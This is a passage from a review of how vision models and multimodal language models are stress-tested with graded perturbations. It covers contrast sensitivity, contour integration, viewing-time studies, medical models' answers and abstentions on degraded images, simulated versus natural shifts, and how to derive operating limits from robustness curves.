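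This experiment shows that people and networks need not learn in different ways just because their gains differ, since changing the starting point was enough to change the pattern of gains. It is weaker support for the claim that people acquire their robustness through experience. An inborn mechanism for suppressing noise would have given people the same starting point, again leaving them only category-specific knowledge to gain.

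### Contrast and fineness of detail

The filtering experiments measure how much detail a picture must keep. A related test measures how faint a pattern can be before an observer misses it, separately for coarse and fine patterns. Spatial frequency is the fineness of a pattern, usually given as the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of the field of view, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The contrast sensitivity function gives the observer's sensitivity at each frequency f:

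S(f) = 1 / c(f)

where c(f) is the threshold contrast. A pattern that becomes visible at a contrast of 0.02 has a sensitivity of 50. People are most sensitive at around 4 to 6 cycles per degree, and less so to coarser and finer patterns.

In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured this function in chat models. They filtered random noise so that the patterns within each image were about equally fine, varied the contrast in 160 steps from 0 to 0.8, and asked questions such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" They estimated each threshold by fitting a Weibull curve to the yes answers. The curve starts at 0 when the contrast is 0, so it cannot represent a model that reports a pattern in a blank image.

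The test covered eight open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their curves differed widely, and most models were less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. The correlation with the human curve ranged from 0.31 for the larger of two Qwen2.5-VL versions to 0.86 for the smaller. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, however, so a model with a hundredth of human sensitivity at every frequency would still have a correlation of 1. LLaVA-1.5 was closest to people in absolute sensitivity, but its correlation was only 0.54. No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve.

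The horizontal position of the models' curves is partly a convention. Converting pixels to degrees of visual angle requires a viewing distance, which is known for a person but doesn't exist for a model. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues assumed 64 pixels per degree. If they had assumed 32, every model's curve would have moved to half the frequency, and its correlation with the human curve would have changed even though the model's answers stayed the same.

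The wording of the question also changed the results. The researchers used 25 versions: ten nouns in place of "pattern", ten words such as "visible" or "noticeable", and five changes of word order. The InternVL2.5 models' answers varied most, while LLaVA-1.5's were more stable. But some of the nouns change the meaning of the question. An image of filtered noise contains "noise" but arguably not "a design", so a different answer may be correct. Changes of word order are a better test of whether a model's apparent ability to see the pattern depends on phrasing. Stable answers don't prove that a model sees well, because a model that always said yes would also be stable.

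In a 2025 study, Cai and colleagues avoided language by measuring how much a pattern changed a network's internal description of an image. They tested vision foundation models, which are large pre-trained vision networks. According to *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which used the same kind of stimuli, no model Cai and colleagues tested had a human-like curve, and many were much less sensitive than people to coarse patterns. Their method tests whether the network registers the pattern at all, whereas a question in words tests whether the pattern affects the answer. Because both methods showed low sensitivity to coarse patterns, the wording of the question is unlikely to be the whole cause. The two studies examined different models, so a tester would have to apply both methods to the same model to find where the information gets lost.

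To test whether contrast thresholds for filtered noise are related to object recognition, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues removed one band of frequencies at a time from photographs, or added noise in that band, and measured the loss of accuracy. They kept the average change in pixel values the same for every band, so a larger change cannot explain a larger loss of accuracy. They show results for two models, InternVL3 with 2 and 8 billion parameters. In both, accuracy fell most when they altered the band where contrast sensitivity peaked.

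That fits the idea that models depend most on the frequencies they detect best. But those frequencies may also carry the most information about the objects, in which case any observer would perform worse without them. The missing control is a model whose sensitivity peaks at a different frequency. If the band where it is most vulnerable moved with the peak, the link between sensitivity and dependence would be much more convincing.

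### Outlines in fragments

Neither contrast nor spatial frequency describes how the parts of an object fit together. People can join separate fragments into a continuous outline, an ability psychologists call contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with outline drawings broken into fragments. It swept through nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the fragments that fit along the outline without overlapping. Fifty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose among 12 categories. Half of them saw short line segments that followed the outline, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction.

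The researchers tested 1,038 networks with a new final layer trained on 120 other fragmented pictures at each level. They also tested many of the networks unaltered. The accuracies below come from straight lines they fitted to the results against the logarithm of the percentage of fragments. The networks' lines describe the pre-trained models. Guessing would score 8%.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a new final layer | Unaltered networks |
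|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Doubling the number of fragments raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for networks with a new final layer and 3 for unaltered networks. The new layer improved accuracy, so part of the original failure came from the readout. A gap with people remained, so most of these networks probably have a deeper problem too. Networks with the new layer matched people at the 12% level, so a test at that level alone would have missed the difference.

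People saw the pictures with the fewest fragments first, then the same objects with more fragments, so they might have learned the objects along the way. Ten other people, five for each type of fragment, saw fragments only at the 100% level, along with the full outlines and the colour photographs. They did about as well on the fragments as the main group. With so few people, this control could rule out a large learning effect but not a small one.

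The May 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any training on the task. Among the other networks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the size of the training set and depended much less on architecture.

Lonnqvist and colleagues attribute success to contour integration, which they measure as accuracy with segments minus accuracy with dots. People did much better with segments. Networks had a smaller advantage on average, though it was larger in those that did well on the task or had trained on more pictures. But a segment, unlike a dot, also shows the direction of the outline at that point, and an observer could use these local directions without linking any fragments. A stricter control would rotate the segments out of line with the outline, so that only the continuity disappeared.

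The correlations may also have a common cause, because a larger training set may improve many abilities at once. Training experiments help test this possibility. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary and fragmented pictures acquired both an advantage for segments and a stronger preference for shape over texture than a network trained specifically to prefer shape. Training on unbroken outlines had little or no such effect, so seeing black-and-white drawings doesn't by itself explain the result. But training on dots also increased the preference for shape, so that preference doesn't depend on fragments with a direction.

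*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a later conference abstract on the same 50 people and 1,038 networks, is more pessimistic. It reports that all the networks fell far below people on fragments, and that their contour integration seemed independent of how well they recognised objects in general. In 2025, the group had reported a correlation of 0.67 between the advantage for segments and ImageNet accuracy in a subset of 50 networks. Averaged over all conditions, including outlines and colour photographs, the best network with a new final layer had scored 55%, against 59% for the average person. "Far below" fits the unaltered networks better, since the best of them scored 36%. The abstract does not mention GPT-4o.

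A design that fails on fragments may still be able to learn to join them. Doshi (2025) found that standard convolutional networks trained on object recognition did not integrate contours as humans do, but could learn to with further training. According to John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, the networks learned this without feedback connections and did best after training on gently curved outlines, the kind people detect most easily. The task therefore does not require feedback, though the brain may still use it.

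Most other tests of shape compare conditions instead of varying severity. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature*, used silhouettes of animals and a second set that kept their local features but disrupted the overall arrangement. Comparing the two sets can show whether an observer uses the arrangement, but not how much disruption it tolerates. Silhouettes and outlines also leave out internal contours, shading and shadows. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that these cues convey shape too, especially from unusual viewpoints. A network that fails on outlines may still use shape when those cues are present.

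### How early do the differences arise?

Using a range of viewing times, Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, tested whether networks match the first stage of human vision. People's answers might diverge from those of networks only later, when memory and feedback within the brain influence them. If so, the errors of people and networks should agree most at some short viewing time, before the later processing takes effect.

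People saw each picture for one of six durations, from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They then had 800 milliseconds to tap one of eight categories on a touchscreen. Each person completed 5,760 trials. The pictures were clean, noisy or blurred. The noise and blur each had one fixed strength, so the experiment sweeps viewing time rather than severity. Ten networks, from AlexNet to a vision transformer trained with CLIP's method, classified the same pictures.

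With 17 milliseconds of viewing time, people were already right about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their error consistency with the networks was near zero at the shortest duration, when they could hardly see anything, and rose with viewing time without an early peak. From 17 milliseconds on, people agreed more with one another than with the networks. Klein and colleagues conclude that late processing is unlikely to explain the differences between people and networks, and suggest the early visual system instead.

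They support this with an estimate of the time available for feedback. The median answer came 694 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Tapping a highlighted button, with no object to recognise, took 367 milliseconds, which leaves about 300 for seeing and deciding. Signals need about 100 milliseconds to reach the part of the brain that responds selectively to objects, so feedback would have had at most about 200. Limiting the analysis to the faster half of the answers did not change the result. The researchers acknowledge that some feedback could still occur in that time, and suggest recording brain activity or rapid eye movements to measure the decision earlier. "Early" here refers to time, and the experiment does not identify a brain area.

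The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so some networks had already learned from them. To check whether this mattered, Klein and colleagues measured how closely pairs of networks agreed on training pictures and on new ones. For clean pictures, agreement differed between the two sets, sometimes drastically. For noisy and blurred pictures, it was nearly the same, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the main result.

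Accuracy is harder to exclude, because a difference in accuracy limits error consistency. The maximum is 0.18 if a person is right on 40% of the pictures and a network on 87%, but 0.80 if the person is right on 91%. An early peak was therefore almost impossible for the more robust networks. The older networks lost far more accuracy under noise and blur, so this limit should have affected them less at short viewing times. Yet they also agreed less with people than people did with one another, which supports the conclusion of Klein and colleagues. A more direct test would adjust the severity at each viewing time until people and network were equally accurate.

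People needed more time with blurred pictures than with noisy ones. At 267 milliseconds, they were right on 87% of the blurred pictures and 91% of the noisy ones, and the gap was wider at short durations. Klein and colleagues speculate that the brain can remove noise in a single forward pass but needs feedback to fill in detail that blur has removed. Blurred pictures might also just provide weaker evidence, which would take longer to accumulate even if feedback played no role.

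Even if the differences arise early, they could come from the training pictures rather than the design of the networks. In 2024, Jang and Tong found that blur training raised networks' error consistency with people, though not to the level found between one person and another. None of the ten networks had this training. Repeating the viewing-time experiment with pairs of networks that differ only in their training pictures would show how much of the early difference blur training removes.

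## What can a sweep say about a system in use?

A system in use will sometimes receive an image that lacks the information needed for its task, such as a retina photograph that is badly out of focus or an X-ray that has lost most of its detail to noise. A doctor can decline to read such an image. If a model gives a diagnosis anyway, the user may not notice that anything is wrong, so a tester needs to know what the model outputs once its accuracy has collapsed.

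### When the image no longer supports an answer

Hao and Floresca tested three vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. MedGemma and LLaVA-Med specialise in medical images, while Ovis is a general-purpose model. The models graded retina photographs for damage from diabetes, classified skin lesions, and answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Every question was multiple choice, and the last option was to withhold an answer. They added noise or blur to the images in 13 steps, and at step 14 they replaced the image with a black one.

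Only MedGemma gave enough correct, confident answers on clean images for a full sweep. LLaVA-Med rarely favoured one option clearly, and Ovis abstained on every clean retina photograph. A model that always abstains makes no errors, so an abstention rate under noise means little without the rate on clean images.

The sweep used only images that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently when they were clean: 256 retina photographs, 346 skin lesions and 128 radiology questions. Its accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and the results don't describe images that it found difficult from the start. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and withheld answers, in that order:

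| Images | Perturbation | Level 4 | Level 7 | Level 10 | Black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Noise | 27 / 38 / 35 | 6 / 18 / 77 | 4 / 7 / 89 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Retina | Blur | 93 / 2 / 5 | 7 / 9 / 84 | 0 / 2 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Skin | Noise | 29 / 71 / 0 | 23 / 77 / 0 | 18 / 82 / 0 | 19 / 82 / 0 |
| Skin | Blur | 72 / 28 / 0 | 19 / 80 / 1 | 17 / 81 / 2 | 19 / 82 / 0 |
| Radiology | Noise | 95 / 6 / 0 | 77 / 17 / 6 | 48 / 31 / 21 | 63 / 25 / 12 |
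| Radiology | Blur | 100 / 0 / 0 | 67 / 20 / 13 | 33 / 24 / 43 | 63 / 25 / 12 |

At noise level 7, MedGemma was right on 6% of the retina photographs and 23% of the skin lesions, and wrong on 18% of the retinas and 77% of the skin lesions. When it did answer, it was right just under a quarter of the time on both, so the difference in accuracy came almost entirely from how often it abstained. An accuracy curve alone would make its work on retinas look worse, so a tester should also plot wrong answers and abstentions.

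With the black image, MedGemma answered "actinic keratosis", a precancerous growth, for all 346 skin lesions, which happened to be right for 64 of them. Its accuracy on radiology questions was higher with a black image than at blur level 10, because it withheld fewer answers. Some of these questions can evidently be answered without the image. Of the 37 that MedGemma got right at every level of noise, 34 had the answer "no". The selection of images also contributes to this, since a question the model answered correctly without using the image would pass the first screening and then still be answered correctly at any level of noise.

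Hao and Floresca also tested the black image without the option to abstain. MedGemma then graded every retina as moderately damaged, which was correct for 25% of them, the chance level for the test's four grades. Its accuracy stayed at 18.5% on skin lesions and rose to 72% on radiology questions. Because the model had to answer, these results cannot show whether it would have abstained in a clinic.

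Even MedGemma's cautious behaviour on retinas depended on the order of the answer options. When the researchers reversed the options, the model no longer abstained on any black retina image. From noise level 4 on, 99% of its answers used the letter it had chosen most often in the original order. That letter had apparently meant abstaining and now meant a healthy eye. A preference for one letter doesn't explain everything, because the model mostly chose other letters when the abstention option was in the middle of the list, though it again never abstained on a black image. A tester who used only the original order would have concluded that the model recognised when it could not see the retina.

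Confidence needs its own curve as well. Hao and Floresca measured it by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of option k. H is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option, and the researchers counted an answer as confident if H was below 0.30. With two options, that means a probability of more than about 91% for one of them. They defined a breaking point as the first level at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. For blurred skin lesions, 79% of the wrong answers from this point up to level 13 were still confident, compared with 82% of the right ones. A clinic that accepted only confident answers would hardly have reduced the proportion of errors. On blurred radiology images, the wrong answers at the breaking point did tend to be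 less confident than the right ones, so the value of such a filter depends on the task.

The evidence on trajectories comes from one small model, but other models are also overconfident on degraded inputs. Hao and Floresca report that in MedQ-Deg, a 2026 benchmark that tested 40 medical models, confidence stayed high or even rose as accuracy fell.

### Do artificial perturbations predict real conditions?

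Hao and Floresca acknowledge that noise and blur added by a computer may not resemble those found in a clinic. The same doubt applies to simulated fog and darkness. In real fog, drivers switch on their headlights, the road is often wet, and a camera adjusts its exposure. A fog sweep leaves all of this out because it changes only one property of a photograph taken in clear weather.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest early test of whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, including those of ImageNet-C. Others used unmodified pictures that differed from the usual test set, such as a new collection gathered in the same way (ImageNetV2), the household objects of ObjectNet, and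 frames from videos.

A model with higher clean accuracy usually does better on any other test set too, so Taori and colleagues first estimated how much accuracy to expect. They fitted a line to the results of the standard models and defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard pictures, acc₂ its accuracy on the different ones, and β(acc₁) the value the line predicts. Suppose standard models with 80% clean accuracy typically score 66% on the new pictures. A model that scores 80% and 75% then has an effective robustness of 9 percentage points.

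By this measure, robustness to artificial changes predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best, but clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Most methods designed to make models robust gave no benefit on the natural sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, but the gains were small. On the new test sets, the best examples among accurate models had an effective robustness of 1 to 2 percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below zero.

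These results are strong evidence against treating an ImageNet-C score as a measure of general robustness. They are weaker evidence against using it to predict performance in fog or with a poor camera, because none of the natural sets sorted its pictures by weather, light or camera quality. A model may fail on ObjectNet because chairs lie on their sides there, which a fog sweep isn't designed to predict. All the models date from 2020 or earlier.

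Contrary to earlier results, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported that DeepAugment, a method that artificially distorts training pictures, also improved accuracy on some natural changes. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, training on two kinds of artificial noise helped networks recognise vehicles photographed in bad weather. Both findings show that training on artificial changes can help in real conditions, but not that a model will fail outdoors at the same severity as in a simulation.

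Recent studies of severity have mostly refined the simulations. Fauzan and Surya's 2026 fog curves express severity in metres of visibility, so a tester could compare them with photographs taken in real fog of known density. As Li and colleagues argue, models trained on web collections have probably seen both real and artificial degradation. The weak link that Taori and colleagues found among ImageNet models may therefore be stronger or weaker today.

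A direct test would be to photograph the same scenes in clear weather and in fog of several measured densities, then add simulated fog of the same densities to the clear pictures. If a model's curves for real and simulated fog agree, the simulation can replace further fieldwork with that camera. If the curves differ but several models rank in the same order under both, the simulation can still be used to choose between models, but not to set a safe limit for any of them.

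### Several perturbations at once

Most sweeps change one thing at a time. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, the medical study, tested noise and blur separately, and *DISTRACT* (2026) does the same with blur, noise, pixelation and compression in video frames. This makes it easy to tell which change caused a failure. But a phone photograph taken indoors in the evening may be blurred, noisy and compressed at once.

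Separate curves for blur and noise don't determine a model's accuracy when the two occur together. Suppose each alone lowers accuracy from 100% to 90%. Together they would lower it to 81% if the failures they cause were unrelated. If they make the same pictures fail, accuracy could stay at 90%. If the model relies on coarse shapes under noise and on the remaining fine detail under blur, accuracy under both could be far below 81%.

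The order of the changes matters too. Suppose a tester adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel and then blurs the picture with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. The blur averages neighbouring pixels and reduces the noise to about 0.03. In a camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds its noise, so the noise stays at 0.2. A simulation that adds the noise first would therefore test a much easier condition.

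Testing every combination of perturbations quickly becomes impractical. Fifteen perturbations at five levels each give 75 conditions, but pairing them at every combination of levels gives 2,625. One compromise is to test each perturbation alone and add a few realistic mixtures.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) took this approach with a current model, Google's gemini-3.8-flash at its low thinking setting. Liu, who works at Google, used 170 computer-made drawings of either networks of dots and lines or small grids of black and white cells. The model had to write down the content of each drawing exactly. In a separate test, it had to write programs to answer 392 counting questions about the drawings, such as how many routes lead from one corner to another.

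Besides single perturbations, mostly at two strengths each, Liu tested a photo-like version that combined a slanted view, slightly wobbly lines, weak blur, uneven lighting, a colour cast, weak noise and moderate JPEG compression. The model read 167 of the 170 clean drawings exactly. These are its results on the degraded ones:

| Perturbation | Read exactly, milder version | Read exactly, stronger version |
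|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (quality 30, 10) | 153 | 160 |
| Blur (1.5, 3 pixels) | 165 | 167 |
| Slanted view (up to 6%, 12%) | 167 | 163 |
| Wobbly lines (3, 6 pixels) | 169 | 170 |
| Half resolution | 165 | |
| Photo-like combination | 160 | |

After Liu corrected for testing ten versions, only JPEG compression at quality 30 caused a statistically significant loss. The stronger compression seemed to do less damage than the milder one, but chance could explain that difference. Sending the clean drawings a second time produced 170 exact readings instead of 167, so differences of two or three drawings mean little.

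The programs were more sensitive. The model's programs correctly answered 364 of the 392 questions with clean drawings, 330 with the photo-like version and 309 with JPEG compression at quality 30. Both losses were significant, and misreading explains most of the loss under JPEG compression. Of the 66 programs that used a misread drawing and that Liu could check, 62 gave the correct count for the drawing as the model had misread it. A few missing lines can make an answer wrong even when the model has read nearly everything correctly, so a tester should measure the final task as well as the reading.

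When the model instead reasoned in words, it answered 257 questions correctly with clean drawings and 244 when Liu sent identical requests again. With degraded drawings, it answered between 238 and 254 correctly. Because the scores on identical requests differed by 13, this test could detect only large effects.

The photo-like combination was not the worst condition, but its components were weaker than the single perturbations, with a JPEG quality of 55 instead of 30 and a blur of 0.8 pixels instead of 1.5. The result therefore doesn't show that combining perturbations does little harm. To learn whether the components make each other worse, a tester would have to run each one alone at the strength it has in the combination. The drawings were also small and easy. Liu did not degrade the grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 dots, and even when these were clean, the same model read fewer than half of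 them exactly in a single upright view. Liu also acknowledges not testing real photographs.

### Typical noise and the worst case

Hao and Floresca repeated their noise sweep with four different random patterns, and the breaking point fell at the same level each time. This consistency makes the average trustworthy, but it doesn't show how the system would respond to a pattern that an attacker has searched for.

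A simple classifier shows how much more harm an attack can do than random noise. Suppose its score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Random changes raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel out, but an attacker can change every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. If a picture has d pixel values, the most harmful change shifts the score about √d times as far as typical random noise of the same overall size. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388. Deep networks do more than add up pixels, so the number is only illustrative, but the cancellation explains how a model can tolerate heavy noise and still be easy to attack.

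A model can also meet a frame it handles badly when nobody is attacking it. Taori and colleagues took short stretches of video in which neighbouring frames looked alike to people, and scored each model on the frame it handled worst out of about 20. Networks trained to resist attacks had higher effective robustness than standard ones, by 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on the other. But actual accuracy matters more to someone deploying a system, and for ResNet-50 this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames, by an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points, because the training also reduced accuracy on ordinary frames.

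A vehicle that brakes whenever a single frame shows an obstacle needs a worst-frame test, because one false alarm can stop it. A system that combines its answers over a second of video can tolerate occasional errors, provided they don't all occur together. A noise sweep can't replace a deliberate attack when testing a system that someone has a motive to deceive, such as a filter for banned images.

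### From a curve to an operating limit

To turn a curve into an operating limit, a tester first decides what error rate is tolerable. Suppose it is 10%. For the invented model A, whose accuracy fell from 98% on clean pictures to 40% at noise 0.3, setting accuracy(s) = 0.90 in the curve's equation and solving for s gives a noise of 0.19. Model B, which declines gradually, reaches 10% errors at a noise of only 0.04. The models' halfway thresholds were much closer, at 0.28 and 0.24, but they are of little use here because both models exceed 10% errors well before reaching them.

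The limit needs an error margin. With 400 test images near the limit, the standard error of the accuracy would be 1.5 percentage points. Model A's curve falls by about 21 points per 0.1 of noise there, so the 95% interval for the limit runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.20. A cautious operator would set the limit at 0.17.

Next, the operator has to find out how often conditions exceed the limit. Suppose that a survey of the camera's pictures finds noise of about 0.1 in 90% of them, 0.2 in 7% and 0.3 in 3%. The overall error rate is then

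Σ wᵢ [1 − accuracy(sᵢ)]

where wᵢ is the share of pictures at severity sᵢ. For model A this comes to about 5%, which sounds acceptable. More than a third of those errors, however, come from the noisiest 3% of pictures. If these all occur on winter nights, the system is unusable on those nights, whatever its yearly average. A survey made in summer would miss the problem altogether.

Statistical intervals leave out the effect of the tester's choices. Hao and Floresca's breaking point for noisy skin images was level 3, with a bootstrap interval of 3 to 3. When they counted all correct answers instead of only confident ones, the breaking point moved to level 10. With a different reference for what a fixed answer would score, it moved to level 1 or 2. Blurring or adding noise after resizing the image, instead of before, also shifted the breaking points by one or two levels. Testers therefore have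 to report an operating limit with its criterion and the point in the processing where they applied the perturbation.

Severity also has to be measurable while the system is running. A weather station can report visibility in metres, and a camera's settings roughly indicate its noise. PSNR and visual information fidelity are harder to use because they compare an image with its clean original, which doesn't exist for a live picture. A limit on either of these scales can be used in tests before deployment, but it isn't enough on its own to determine when a vehicle should slow down.

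### Should a system see whatever people can see?

A fixed limit requires someone to choose a tolerable error rate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, derive the requirement from human performance instead. They argue that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's decisions either. They had in mind safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, that take over a task people normally do.

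To find out how much change people tolerate, the researchers recruited about 2,000 participants through Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw pictures for 200 milliseconds and decided whether they showed a car. For each of eight perturbations, the researchers collected five answers to each of 1,000 altered pictures and as many to the originals. They measured severity as visible change, on nearly the same 0-to-1 scale that Shen and colleagues later adopted, and looked for the point where human accuracy dropped significantly. People tolerated changes up to 0.98 for defocus blur, 0.94 for JPEG compression, 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.84 for frost, but only 0.48 for shifts in colour.

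Hu and colleagues then state two requirements for changes within the range that people tolerate. The system must be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals, and its answers must stay as consistent as they do under the slightest changes. The second requirement can apply to unlabelled pictures, since it only compares the system's answers with one another.

They checked the first requirement on a ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise. Its accuracy within the human range was 0.45 percentage points lower than on the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To be 95% confident that there is no loss, they require

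loss + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

Here the left side is about 1.45 points, so the network failed. But the measured loss is smaller than its uncertainty, so the test could not rule out a loss and did not detect one either. A model with no loss would fail this check 95% of the time. Allowing a small margin would make the rule more practical. With a margin of 2 points, for example, ResNet-50 would have passed.

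The check is also lenient because it averages over the whole range that people tolerate. A system that lost 20 points on the most severe tenth of the test pictures and nothing on the rest would lose only 2 points on average. Plotting the full curve would reveal the drop. Both requirements are also relative, so a weak model can meet them. In one of Hu and colleagues' illustrations, ResNet-50 gets one picture in three right both before and after the change, which meets the accuracy requirement.

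The human range depends on the viewing time and on the search for a statistically significant drop. An experiment with fewer answers would detect the drop only at a higher severity, making people appear more tolerant. The range did not change noticeably when the researchers recalculated it from random subsets of 60% of the pictures, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of picture. On the tiny images of CIFAR-10, another standard collection, people tolerated JPEG compression only up to 0.60.

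When a system replaces a person, the human-based requirement helps identify failures that a driver or inspector would not expect, and nobody has to justify a particular percentage. But it sets no standard for conditions in which people fail too. A car that cannot see through dense fog meets the requirement if people can't see through it either, even though the car still needs a rule for stopping. The requirement can also include robustness to conditions that never occur at a particular site. Where people are not good enough, as in some medical screening, matching them is too low a standard. An operator can use the human range to decide which failures are unacceptable and a fixed limit to decide when the system must hand over or stop.

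### What testing tools automate

Open-source tools now automate much of the routine work. The software company Kitware develops one of them, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, and describes it in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. A tester loads a model and a dataset, chooses from dozens of perturbations such as fog, atmospheric turbulence, sensor noise and lens distortion, and sets their ranges. The toolkit helps generate the altered images, run the model at each setting and plot how performance changes. Hu and colleagues have published their code for checking human-based requirements, and Taori and colleagues have published their collection of models and tests.

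Automation makes a sweep repeatable and easy to run, but the tester still has to choose perturbations that match the hazards. Hu and colleagues chose theirs using a safety checklist for computer vision. They judged 954 of its 1,470 entries relevant to single images and used those to screen 50 perturbations from two software libraries. Of these, 45 corresponded to a hazard and 31 could vary continuously. They tested eight of the 31. This method would miss a hazard for which no library has a perturbation, such as a cracked lens, unless someone wrote the code for it.

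The tester also has to decide which perturbations to combine and in what order, whether the model may abstain, and how many errors are acceptable. Altered images alone cannot show that a toolkit's fog behaves like the fog at a particular airport. Kitware presents simulation as a way to decide where real data is most worth collecting, rather than as a complete replacement for it. This is sensible, since a few hundred real pictures near the predicted limit can show whether the limit is in the right place.
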